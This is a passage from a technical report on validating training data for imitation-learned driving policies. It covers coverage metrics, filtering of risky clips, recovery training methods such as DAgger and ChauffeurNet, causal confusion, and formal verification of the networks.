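| Merge, dense traffic, rain | 150 | 70 | 80 | 47% |
| Merge, dense traffic, snow | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| The other nine combinations | 98,800 | 600 | 98,200 | 0.6% |

The developer wants at least 100 clips of each full combination, and the other nine exceed this minimum both before and after filtering. Filtering lowers coverage of full combinations by only four percentage points, from 96% (1,150/1,200) to 92% (1,100/1,200), but it leaves the policy with only 20 examples of merging into dense traffic in snow.

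With *k* = 2 and the same minimum of 100, coverage is 100% before and after. Merges in light traffic provide enough clips for the pair "merge, snow", and lane keeping provides enough for "dense traffic, snow". Pair coverage therefore does not show the damage, so a developer should also count triples for the conditions in which risky driving is common.

Some situations are similarly scarce in real recordings. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) extracted more than 200,000 scenarios from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. These included 102,308 cases of following a vehicle at steady speed but only 819 of merging into an occupied lane. They combined ten kinds of scenario with 18 tags describing the surrounding vehicles, and all 180 combinations had at least ten examples. The scarcest combination, changing lane with a vehicle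 behind in the next lane while a nearby vehicle moves to the right, had 12.

A filter that removed three of those 12 would leave nine, one short of the minimum, and coverage would fall from 100% to 1,799/1,800. A loss that size is quite possible, since a filter would remove four or five of the 12 at the 37% violation rate that Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues found for the safe-distance rule.

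### Recounting and filling the gaps

Recounting after deleting a clip takes little compute. With ten attributes, each clip counts towards 45 pairs and 120 triples, and deleting it lowers each of those counts by one. The developer can then list every combination that has fallen below its minimum. If the developer instead keeps the clip and replaces its risky action with a safe one, the counts don't change.

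New recordings have to pass the same filter. In the example, the developer needs 80 more clips of merging into dense traffic in snow. If 60% of such clips fail, as before, the cars must record about 200 to get 80 that pass. The situations that lose the largest share of their clips to filtering therefore also need the most ordinary recording for each usable clip. Clips from trained drivers told to merge carefully might fail less often, but those drivers might also drive less like the people the car will meet.

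Simulation can also fill gaps. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka started with five images described by six attributes. Their software chose six more combinations of attribute values and rendered them in the CARLA simulator, so that the 11 images covered every possible pair of values from different attributes. But the images were stills for a vehicle detector, so nobody had to decide what the car should do. A simulated clip for a driving policy also needs an action worth copying and other road users who behave realistically.

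### Does higher coverage make a safer car?

Targeted data collection can have a large effect with very few clips. The most direct evidence comes from Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They added clips of two rare kinds of scenario in which their policy performed badly, while keeping the whole dataset at 2 million clips. Increasing one kind from 643 clips to 1,485 reduced the policy's error in that scenario by 17%, and increasing the other from 4,972 to 21,836 reduced it by 33%.

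The error in this experiment is the distance between the policy's planned path and the path the human driver took. It measures safety imperfectly, because a path close to the human one can still hit something and a different path can be safe. Zheng and colleagues also tested policies in a simulator where the car followed the policy's plans. Safety scores there improved quickly as the dataset grew, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 clips. They suggest that a better mix of situations would now help more than extra volume, but they report no simulator test of the two targeted additions.

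Another of their experiments gives some support to counting pairs. They left two kinds of scenario out of the training data, including steering around an obstacle at high speed. With 50,000 training clips, the policy had larger errors in these scenarios than in similar ones it had trained on, but with 2 million clips the difference mostly disappeared, apparently because the policy could combine fast driving with what it had learned about passing obstacles slowly. A developer may not need examples of every full combination if the dataset is large enough, though this experiment too measured error as distance from the human path.

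In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) found a much weaker relationship. They trained a planner on recordings from Singapore and tested it on scenes from Boston. They scored each Boston scene by multiplying its coverage in the Singapore data by one minus its complexity. Higher scores went with smaller errors, but the correlations were only about −0.09 to −0.10, so the score accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in error. Because the score combines coverage with complexity, that 1% can't be attributed to coverage alone. They also described the scenes very coarsely, using nine patterns such as "on a roundabout" or "vehicle ahead", none of which covered weather.

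Results from software testing also cast doubt on whether covering more situations helps find more faults. Hawkins and Alexander put faults into the control software of a simulated car and compared randomly generated tests with tests chosen to cover 216 kinds of situation. In the same computing time, the chosen tests covered about 80% of the situations and the random ones 36%, yet the two methods found the faults about equally well. Hawkins and Alexander expect coverage to be more useful for mature software, and their experiment did not involve training data. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of research on neural networks, reports that empirical studies have challenged the link between higher coverage and finding more errors.

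A developer can also reach a coverage target without making the car any safer. De Gelder and colleagues note that two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, cover every moment of a recording. Adding attributes doesn't necessarily prevent this. With ten attributes of three values each, 27 well-chosen clips are enough to cover all 405 pairs of values at least once. At 20 seconds per clip, nine minutes of driving would reach 100% coverage.

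Such a result is harder to achieve if the minimum counts are higher or if someone other than the developer chooses the attributes. An auditor would still learn more from the counts than from the percentage. If the dataset has only 20 clips of merging into dense traffic in snow, the developer can record or simulate more, or exclude those conditions from the ODD.

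## What does a policy lose if it never sees risky driving?

A policy trained only on good driving has few examples of getting out of a bad position, and its own small errors can put it in one. Deleting every clip with risky driving may therefore leave the car worse at handling danger. A developer can avoid much of this loss by keeping the dangerous situations and either replacing the driver's dangerous action with a safe response or labeling it as wrong. Experiments on robots and simulated cars support this, but few of them involved road traffic.

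### How a small error grows

Suppose a policy learned from drivers who all kept within 20 cm of the lane centre. It steers a little too far to the right, leaving the car 30 cm off centre, where the training data has no examples. The next action is therefore more likely to be wrong, and the car drifts to 50 cm. By then the network's output could be almost anything, including more steering to the right. The recorded drivers could easily have corrected the first error, but they never made it, so the clips don't show the correction.

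Researchers call it covariate shift when a policy's own actions lead it into situations that differ from those in its training data. The problem doesn't arise when a network labels photographs, because a wrong label on one photograph doesn't change the next photograph.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let *ε* be the policy's average error rate per step in the situations that the expert reaches, let *T* be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If *J* is the expected total cost, then

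*J*(policy) ≤ *J*(expert) + *εT*².

Over *T* steps, the chance that the policy departs from the expert at least once is at most *εT*. Until it does, the car is exactly where the expert would have taken it. After that, the loss is at most 1 at each remaining step, and so at most *T* in total. Multiplying the two bounds gives *εT*².

With *ε* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the extra cost can reach 0.1 × 100 = 10. If errors did not compound and each cost at most 1, the extra cost would be at most 0.1. Doubling the drive to 200 steps quadruples the limit with compounding to 40 and doubles the limit without it to 0.2.

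This is a worst case, and driving errors are often easier to correct. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) defines *u* as the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The total extra cost is then at most *uεT*, provided that *ε* is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. In the example above, *u* = 5 gives a bound of 0.5. The value of *u* is small for drifting 30 cm in a wide lane, because any competent driver can steer back, but it may be very large for pulling out in front of a fast lorry.

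Quadratic growth may also depend partly on the training method. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed plain imitation with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a network more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. They proved that the performance gap between the network and the expert grows only linearly with task length if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. After adjusting scores for length, they found that longer tasks did not make imitation worse in tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game.

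Those conditions fit recorded traffic poorly. A network whose input is a list of nearby vehicles can't reproduce a driver's response to a pedestrian's wave, and a fleet's drivers don't all do the same thing in the same situation. Foster and colleagues found that when experts vary in this way, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, though growth becomes linear again under a condition similar to a small *u*. They also accept that plain imitation is probably unstable in practice, for reasons that current theory doesn't capture well.

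### DAgger: the learner makes the mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which starts by training a policy to imitate an expert. The trained policy then drives, makes mistakes, and reaches situations the expert would have avoided. The expert gives the correct action for each of those situations, and the developer adds these pairs to the dataset and retrains the policy on all of it. The dataset never includes the policy's wrong actions as examples to copy.

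The researchers tested DAgger in a kart-racing video game, on a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. With plain imitation, more laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all very similar and none showed how to recover. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the policy trained by plain imitation often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no examples of what to do right beside one.

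Using DAgger in a real car means letting a flawed policy drive in traffic, then having someone label what they would have done at each moment. Those labels can also be poor. In *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) tried DAgger in a racing simulator with a scripted expert that steers towards the nearest point on a planned route. Far from that route, the expert's labels became erratic and too aggressive, and the resulting policy drove worse than one trained by plain imitation.

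### ChauffeurNet: invented mistakes

In *ChauffeurNet*, Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 26 million examples, or 60 days of continuous driving, and found that this was not enough for plain imitation. To add examples of recovery without putting a car in danger, they created artificial mistakes in software. They moved the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve that led back to the original path.

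Some of these invented paths ran off the road or into other vehicles. The researchers kept them because the real recordings contained no collisions, and added penalties for overlapping another road user or leaving the road. They gave the artificial examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the network would not learn to swerve habitually.

They compared five versions in simulation, with 20 variations of each scenario. All five coped with stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane following. When the car started off-centre and at an angle before a bend, the version trained by plain imitation recovered in none of the 20 variations. Adding the artificial paths let the car recover in the half with lower starting speeds, and the two versions that also gave the penalties more weight relative to imitation recovered in all 20. Four of the five versions hit a parked car about half the time.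 The best version hit it in 10% of cases, some of which may have been unavoidable at the starting speed. However, in two variations that version grazed the edge of the road while trying to get round a slow car.

On 10,000 recorded examples, plain imitation stayed closer to the human path than the best version did, although it drove far worse. Zheng and colleagues also measured error as distance from the human path when they added clips of rare scenarios, so their results can't show whether a policy has learned to recover.

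ChauffeurNet also suggests that sanitising deserves less of the blame when a policy can't recover from its errors. The plain imitator failed to recover even though nobody had filtered risky driving out of its data, and the same happened with the kart. Ordinary human driving contains few recoveries even before filtering. Keeping the reckless clips would add some, but those would start from human mistakes, such as cutting in, rather than from a network's small steering errors.

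### Training on the consequences

Developers increasingly let the policy drive in simulation during training, so that each action changes what it encounters next. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey from NVIDIA, calls this closed-loop training and describes it as a way to reduce covariate shift. According to the survey, plain imitation is still the dominant approach. Closed-loop training has become harder as more systems drive directly from sensor data, because the simulator must generate realistic images, not just a list of vehicles. Some systems add reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards and penalties. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites two examples, PlannerRFT and Poutine, that use it to refine a model after earlier training.

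The newer method still uses the older ideas. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, by training it in scenes reconstructed from recordings. About 103,000 of its examples are ordinary human driving. In a second kind of example, software has shifted the car's position and the target is what the driver did next, as in ChauffeurNet. A third kind starts from situations that the policy reached by itself, and a teacher supplies the path, as in DAgger. A fourth also starts from the policy's own driving but has no target, only penalties relating to road edges, lanes and other road users.

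### Pushing the expert towards danger

MPC-SafeGIL, a method from Qiu and colleagues, produces recovery examples during the demonstration. At each step, software simulates many sequences of control inputs, finds those that would keep the robot furthest from a collision, and pushes the robot the opposite way. The robot carries out the expert's command plus the push, but the dataset contains only the expert's command. Every stored action is therefore the expert's response to a situation that the pushes made dangerous.

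One of the three systems they tested it on was a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a field of obstacles. With pushes of up to 30% of the control range, the trained policies collided in 37% of runs, and with pushes of up to 70% they collided in 19%. Pushes beyond a certain strength did harm because they left the robot in positions from which even the expert could not recover.

In the racing simulator, on a track that was not in the training data, the policy covered 68 m on average before it hit the edge or finished the lap, compared with 26 m for plain imitation and 43 to 49 m for imitation with random pushes. The third system, a real miniature quadrotor, completed 9 of 12 flights without a collision, compared with 3 of 12 for plain imitation. The plain imitation policy would back away from an obstacle and then keep flying backwards, even when there was an opening ahead, because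 its training data had few examples of backward flight.

Twelve flights is a small sample, and all three experts were computer programs. Pushing a human driver towards a lorry on a public road would be irresponsible, so a developer would have to collect such demonstrations in a simulator or on a test track.

### Learning from failures

The method of Cao and colleagues, which keeps unsafe demonstrations instead of deleting them, divides simulated racing laps into those that succeeded and those that failed. Every situation in a successful lap counts as safe. A failed lap also contains safe situations, since a car that crashes at the last bend may have driven well until then. The method therefore discards any situation from a failed lap that lies in among nearby safe ones, and trains a classifier, the safety critic, on the rest. The policy then minimises

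(distance from the expert's action)² − *λ* log *p*,

where *p* is the critic's estimate of the probability that the next situation is safe, and *λ* sets how much safety counts. An error towards the wall costs more than an equally large error away from it, which plain imitation doesn't distinguish.

With a camera and speed measurements as input, the policy completed 50 laps in a row within 80 rounds of training, while the baseline never completed more than 10. The policy took 5.7 seconds a lap, compared with 4.8 for the expert. Training was unstable, and the researchers recommend stopping when performance peaks. The failed laps came from runs that mixed the expert with the half-trained policy, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would handle reckless human drivers. The track also had no other traffic.

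In *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), people mark a small number of whole trajectories as unwanted, for example those in which a driver runs a red light. Nobody has to say which moment was wrong. The method learns a cost between 0 and 1 for each situation and action, such that an unwanted trajectory *N* tends to have a higher total cost *C* than a trajectory *U* from the large general dataset. The model's probability that *N* is the worse of the two is

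exp(*C*(*N*)) / (exp(*C*(*N*)) + exp(*C*(*U*))),

and training pushes this towards 1. The policy then imitates the general dataset, with a penalty for the costs it is likely to run up later.

Burnwal and colleagues use driving to explain the idea but did not test it on driving. Their six simulated tasks involved robots that walk or swim under a speed limit and a simple robot that must avoid hazards. They report outperforming the best alternative by a factor of nearly 2.8, averaged over the six tasks. In one task, reducing the number of unwanted trajectories from 50 to 5 made the policy less safe, presumably because five examples show only some of the ways to go wrong.

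### Risky situations and risky targets

Read literally, the guarantee that Cheng and colleagues proposed would exclude a clip of a dangerous cut-in even if its only use were to penalise cutting in. The purpose of the guarantee is narrower, since it is there to stop the car from copying bad driving. A developer could therefore give every example one of three roles: a target to imitate, a negative example, or unused. The guarantee would then be

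for every (*x*, *a*) in *D* that serves as a target: if *φ*(*x*), then *ψ*(*a*).

The situation *x* can be as dangerous as the developer likes, as long as the action *a* is a safe response to it. The original formula also allowed this, because it restricted only the action. A filter that deletes every clip with a low time to collision is much stricter.

The methods above differ in whether they would meet this version:

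| Method | Source of risky situations | Does the policy still imitate risky actions? | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | The policy's own mistakes | Only if the expert's answer is risky | Video games |
| ChauffeurNet | Shifted recordings | Yes, at low weight | Simulated and real road driving |
| MPC-SafeGIL | Computed pushes | Only if the expert's answer is risky | Simulated walking robot and racing car, real quadrotor |
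| Constraint-aware imitation | Failed laps | Yes, if the expert takes risks, but with a penalty | Simulated racing |
| OSIL | Trajectories marked as unwanted | Yes, but with a penalty | Simulated control tasks |

ChauffeurNet fails the training-data requirement because its invented paths include collisions. Even the best version used ordinary imitation on a random half of its examples, so it was still trained to reproduce some of those collisions. OSIL fails because it imitates everything in the general dataset, including the unsafe trajectories, and relies on the penalty to outweigh them. That may work well, but safety then depends on the outcome of training, which an auditor can't confirm by checking the data.

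Negative labels also convey less than examples of safe responses do. A label that marks a left turn as wrong doesn't teach the policy to avoid turning right into a barrier. Incorrect labels can do harm. If software marked the swerve around the fallen pallet as negative, the policy would learn not to swerve when it should.

### A driver who cuts in and then recovers

A 20-second motorway clip illustrates the difference. For the first five seconds, the driver follows another car at a safe distance in the right-hand lane at 30 m/s. Between seconds 5 and 8, the driver moves left and ends up 8 m behind a van also travelling at 30 m/s. The driver then decelerates at 1 m/s² for three seconds and stays at 27 m/s. The nearest car behind the driver in that lane is 100 m away. By the end of the clip, the gap to the van has grown to almost 40 m.

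A filter that rates each clip by its shortest headway would delete all 20 seconds, because 8 m at 30 m/s is a headway of only 0.27 s. Two rules about actions would separate the good driving from the bad:

- If moving left would put the car less than one second behind another vehicle, the leftward velocity is at most 0.3 m/s.
- If the headway is below one second and the gap is not growing, the car slows down.

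The cut-in breaks the first rule, but the recovery satisfies the second, so seconds 8 to 20 can stay in the dataset as an example of what to do when the car is too close to a van. The developer can leave out the cut-in, use it as a negative example, or replace the action with staying in lane. Replacing the action is easy at second 5 but harder at second 7, when the car is across the line and someone has to decide whether steering back is safer than carrying on.

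The excluded section also has to begin before second 5 if the network predicts a path rather than a single action. ChauffeurNet's output covers two seconds, so an example that starts at second 4 has a target path that includes the first second of the cut-in, even though the driver has not yet done anything wrong. The developer would have to exclude every example that starts between seconds 3 and 8, which is five seconds of driving instead of three.

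The recovery examples also contain evidence of the mistake being corrected. If the network's input includes the car's recent motion, the network could learn to drop back only when the car has just moved left, and not when a van cuts in ahead. Bansal and colleagues describe a similar fault, in which a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. They hid the car's past motion in half of the training examples to force the network to use other information, and the same remedy might work here.

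OSIL marks the whole clip as unwanted. If drivers drop back in most of the marked clips and rarely elsewhere, the learned penalty may wrongly apply to dropping back as well as to cutting in. Labeling each second separately avoids this but takes reviewers more work.

That work could save useful data. In the earlier example, the filter removed 98,000 risky clips out of ten million. If each contained 12 seconds of good recovery, deleting them whole would discard about 327 hours of it. The policy could learn from those hours how to recover from tailgating and bad lane changes, but it would still need examples from simulation or its own driving to learn how to recover from a slow drift towards the kerb.

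## Does a network trained on clean data drive safely?

Clean training data doesn't guarantee a safe network. Cheng and colleagues trained several networks on the same validated data, and some of them could still suggest moving left at about 2 m/s when another car was alongside on the left. A network can match every training example and still behave badly in situations between them, or take the right action in response to the wrong cue. A mathematical proof can rule out some of these faults, but proofs about driving have so far covered only very small networks.

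### The motorway case study

The motion predictor of Cheng and colleagues outputs its probability distribution as a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped curves. They required the mean leftward velocity to stay below a threshold, which they don't state, whenever a vehicle was on the left.

With 84 inputs, tests could only sample the situations in which the network might break this rule. To cover all of them, the researchers used the encoding from *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017). A standard way to write a ReLU neuron, whose output *y* is the larger of zero and its weighted sum *s*, as linear constraints is to add a switch *b* that is either 0 or 1:

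*y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *s*, *y* ≤ *s* + *M*(1 − *b*), *y* ≤ *Mb*,

where *M* is a number larger than *s* can ever be in size. If *b* = 1, the only solution is *y* = *s*, and if *b* = 0, it is *y* = 0. With these constraints for every neuron, and another stating that a vehicle is on the left, the solver looks for the largest leftward velocity. It doesn't have to try every setting of the switches. By temporarily allowing fractions, it can calculate an upper limit for a whole group of settings, and it discards the group if that limit is below a velocity it has already found.

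| Network (layers × neurons per layer) | Largest mean leftward velocity with a vehicle on the left | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5 seconds |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 9 minutes |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 seconds |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 11 minutes |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 hours |
| 4 × 60 | Not found before the time limit | – |
| 4 × 60 | Proved never to exceed 3 m/s | 3.1 hours |

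At 2.11 m/s a car crosses a 3.5-metre lane in less than two seconds, and at 0.47 m/s it takes more than seven. Two of the networks would have the safety property if the threshold were 1 m/s, but none of the five with a known maximum would have it at the 0.3 m/s used in the earlier example of a lane-change rule. Proving a limit for the largest network was easier than finding its maximum, because the solver could discard any group of settings as soon as the group's upper limit fell below 3 m/s. But a car moving left at 3 m/s would cross the lane in little more than a second, so this proof is little evidence that the network is safe.

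All the networks were trained on the same data, yet their maximum velocities differ by a factor of more than four, so the data check can't have settled whether a network has the property. The experiment is weaker evidence about how clean data affects driving on real roads, because the solver's worst case may be a combination of 84 numbers that traffic never produces. The mean can also hide a dangerous suggestion. A distribution that gives 70% to staying in lane and 30% to moving left at 1.5 m/s has a mean of only 0.45 m/s.

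The description of the data is ambiguous too. Cheng and colleagues write that they validated that the data "never contains such inputs", but they don't describe how. The phrase probably means that no driver moved left towards a car. It could also mean that no car was ever on the left, in which case the networks had no examples from which to learn the rule.

### Same data, different drivers

Training compares a network with the drivers only in the recorded situations, so two networks can agree on all of those situations and differ everywhere else. Which one training produces depends on the network's size, its random starting weights and the order of the examples. Deleting risky clips rules out some bad networks, but many others still fit the remaining data.

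The networks in the motorway study differed in size. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Their networks learned from a program in the CARLA simulator that had access to the exact position of every road user, obeyed the traffic rules and never crashed, so an audit would have found no reckless drivers to remove.

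One study trained the same network 12 times with different seeds and reported that the success rate in dense traffic could change by up to 42%. Starting from weights already trained to recognise photographs reduced this variation only to 38%. Of two networks that differed only in their seed, one used more throttle and hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop when there was no danger and ran out of time.

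Their best policy completed 42% of dense-traffic routes in the town where it had trained, and 24% in a new town with new weather. A route failed if the car hit anything or took too long. The networks were small by current standards and trained by default on ten hours of driving. More data did not solve the problem in this experiment. Most of the best results came from ten hours of driving rather than 50 or 100, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety in the extra driving.

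### The right action for the wrong reason

Some of these failures have a more specific cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network whose camera can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can match the recorded actions by braking when the light is on, without responding to pedestrians. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake. Every recorded action was correct, so a data predicate would pass them all.

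The network would also pass a test on recordings held back from training. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game, which compared a policy given the car's past positions with one that wasn't. The policy with past positions predicted the held-back human driving better, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the collision counts varied widely.

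Their remedy is to train one network that works with any selection of its inputs hidden, then find the selection that gives the best driving. The search requires letting the network drive or asking an expert for more answers, because the recordings alone aren't enough to distinguish the cause of an action from something that accompanies it.

Codevilla and colleagues found a similar fault in their simulated car and called it the inertia problem. A car waiting at a red light is almost always still stationary in the next frame, so the network can learn that a stationary car should stay where it is, and may never set off again after stopping. The clips behind this fault show drivers waiting lawfully, and the share of routes that failed because of it grew as the researchers added more data. When they also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image, its success rate in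 a new town rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck.

Later researchers disagreed about the diagnosis. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses policies that repeat their previous action, and proposes a remedy that doesn't require the policy to drive during training. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues argue that the problem is covariate shift and has little to do with causality. They point out that the network in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could observe everything that influenced the expert, so plain imitation would have learned the right policy from unlimited data covering every situation. On this view, the fault lies in limited data or in a network that can't represent the expert's behaviour. That would make coverage and simulated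 practice more promising than a search for the true causes. Neither explanation, however, implies that removing risky clips would help.

The problem persists in networks newer than those of 2019. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that a planner could reach state-of-the-art scores on recorded drives using only the car's own status, such as its speed. *CausalVAD* (2026) describes a planner whose error rises sharply when it loses its speed input. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls causal confusion a persistent challenge, even though researchers have tried remedies ranging from hiding the car's past motion to reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes.

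Models that explain their decisions in words may have the same weakness. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained vision-language models on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing and keeping speed. One model, trained to reason about what would have prevented the accident, changed its decision in 52% of cases when they hid the object that caused the accident, and in 55% when they hid irrelevant objects. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause was hidden.

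*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affected the car and how. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. These scores had no significant correlation with how accurately the models predicted the car's path. A developer therefore can't take accurate path predictions as a sign that a model is responding to the right things.

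### What a proof found after 1,000 runs without a crash

Letting the policy drive is a better test than comparing it with recordings, but it can still miss a great deal. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) studies a simulated car that follows another in a single lane and can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The networks learned to drive by reinforcement learning in a simulator rather than from recorded drivers, so the study is more relevant to gaps in training experience than to risky examples.

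Their method has two steps. They first used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, to prove that the car never hits the one in front if all its actions meet a certain condition. The condition is that the gap left after the action still meets a requirement like the RSS safe distance. A second tool, NCubeV, then checked whether the network always meets the condition:

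for every situation *x*: if *I*(*x*), then *S*(*x*, *F*(*x*)).

Here *I*(*x*) means that braking can still prevent a collision, and *S*(*x*, *a*) means that action *a* is safe in situation *x*. This has the same form as the written rule about the left lane. A network that passed would be safe on a drive of any length, as long as traffic and brakes matched the model's assumptions.

NCubeV found 14,917 regions of inputs containing unsafe actions for the first network, and the car crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 simulated runs in which the car in front made an emergency stop. Prebet and colleagues traced these failures to the training environment, where other cars rarely braked hard, the network's own car always had full braking power, and runs seemed to start from a narrow range of situations.

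They had already found that the simulator didn't match its written specification. Its default "brake" command only lowered a target speed, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond by speeding up to 15 m/s. They therefore trained their own networks with commands that acted on the brakes directly.

For a second network, the researchers gave the other cars a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each control step. They used only two layers of 16 neurons because verification time grows exponentially with network size. The car had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car, but NCubeV found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. About 220 starting points led to a crash even if the car braked at once, which they attribute to the simulator's coarse time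 steps. With finer steps, almost all the crashes that the network itself had caused still occurred.

The results of the tests and the proof attempt are compatible. By the same calculation as for an audit of clips, 1,000 runs without a crash give 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 0.3% for runs that start in the same way. The number of unsafe regions doesn't measure how often a car would enter one. A developer needs realistic tests to estimate how often the car crashes, but needs the proof to claim that it brakes in time in *every* situation.

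### How large a network can a proof cover?

The largest network in the 2017 study had 240 neurons. If its layers were fully connected, it had about 16,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters, before the output layer. The models that Oh and Lee tested have 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, so even the smallest is about 60,000 times as large as the 2017 network. Carmakers rarely publish the size of the networks in their cars.

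Verification tools can handle much larger networks when they check a narrower property. *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of automated drug dosing, gives a limit of 68 million nodes for one tool, Marabou. *Veriphi* (2026) describes checking a logistics model with 105.8 million parameters in an average of 2.6 seconds per problem. The check tested whether the model's answer to one problem would hold under changes of up to 5% in the input, and it succeeded for 4 of the 10 problems tried. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls this type of property, which concerns small changes around one known input, the most widely studied. The lane-change rule covers a far larger set of inputs because it applies to every situation with a car on the left.

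Two other publications report limits on the size of network that current tools can verify. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) finds that many tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks of a simple type. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports that all existing verifiers work only on networks far smaller than modern foundation models, the large pretrained networks that developers adapt to many tasks.

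Verifying a policy that drives from camera images would take more than a faster solver, because nobody can define which arrays of pixels show a car on the left. It is easier to define a change to a known image, such as a drop in brightness, and prove that the steering stays within limits. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) argues that describing such disturbances is what limits verification for automated driving, and says that using verification on policies that drive directly from sensor data "remains largely unexplored".

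### Is clean data one necessary layer?

Besides the data check and formal verification, Cheng and colleagues suggested research on training with known rules, which they call hints. For the left-lane rule, training could penalise the network for breaking the rule in invented situations. *Vancomycert* trains a dosing network this way, using a written specification alongside ordinary data. It does not evaluate how well the network chooses doses, so it doesn't show how much the added rule reduces performance.

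Runtime checks add protection after training. Prebet and colleagues tried two on their first network. A monitor replaced any unsafe action with braking, and a shield chose the most probable action that was safe. Either one reduced crashes behind a braking car from 99.6% of runs to none without changing the network. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* notes that such checks disrupt the policy and take computing time at every step. One way to reduce both problems is to prove the network safe over most of its inputs and run the check only on the rest. A runtime check also needs accurate measurements. If the sensors miss the car in front, the check will let an unsafe action through.

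Checking the training data against a written rule seems unnecessary if a runtime check can enforce that rule. This is consistent with Salay and Czarnecki's preference for programming such rules.

For behaviour without a written rule, a developer could still skip the data check and test the finished policy. A good argument for this is that passengers are exposed to the policy's driving, not to the training clips, and the experiments with different seeds show that the two are only loosely connected. A policy trained on reckless drivers could in principle pass every test.

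Testing also has limits. A car must drive about three million kilometres without a serious crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below one per million kilometres. The result applies only to the version of the network tested, so a developer who retrains it needs new evidence, even if the data hasn't changed. The developer can reuse a validated dataset, although it is weaker evidence about any particular network. Tests are also unlikely to reveal a fault that somebody planted in the data to appear only under a rare trigger, but records of where each clip came from might expose the supplier.

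Driving behaviour that no written rule covers is hard to judge in both the training data and the policy. A reviewer who can't tell whether a recorded driver merged into too small a gap on a wet road will have the same difficulty when the policy does it. But test drives may contain far fewer merges than a dataset of ten million clips, which is a reason to review the policy first and use its failures to decide which clips to examine.

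Data validation is therefore not strictly necessary, and its value depends on how many faults it prevents that the other checks would miss. Measuring this would require comparing networks trained on filtered and unfiltered data, as described earlier, with many random seeds for each version of the dataset. If success rates can vary as much between seeds as Codevilla and colleagues found, comparing just one network from each version could favour either version by chance.

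## What is there to validate when the model is pretrained or learns in simulation?

The checks described so far assume that a driving policy learns only from recorded clips. Many policies of 2025 and 2026 start from a model trained on images and text from the web, then imitate recorded drivers, and finally practise to improve a numerical score. Checking the recordings covers only the imitation step. Some policies learn without any human driving data, so their developers have to validate the score and the simulated traffic.

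### A driving model built in stages

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and text, and outputs text and a planned path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how one was trained. The model produces a short explanation, for example that it is slowing for a stop sign, along with a plan for about six seconds of driving. *VLADriveBench* (2026) describes a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, which has the same architecture and was trained with reinforcement learning to make the explanation and the path agree.

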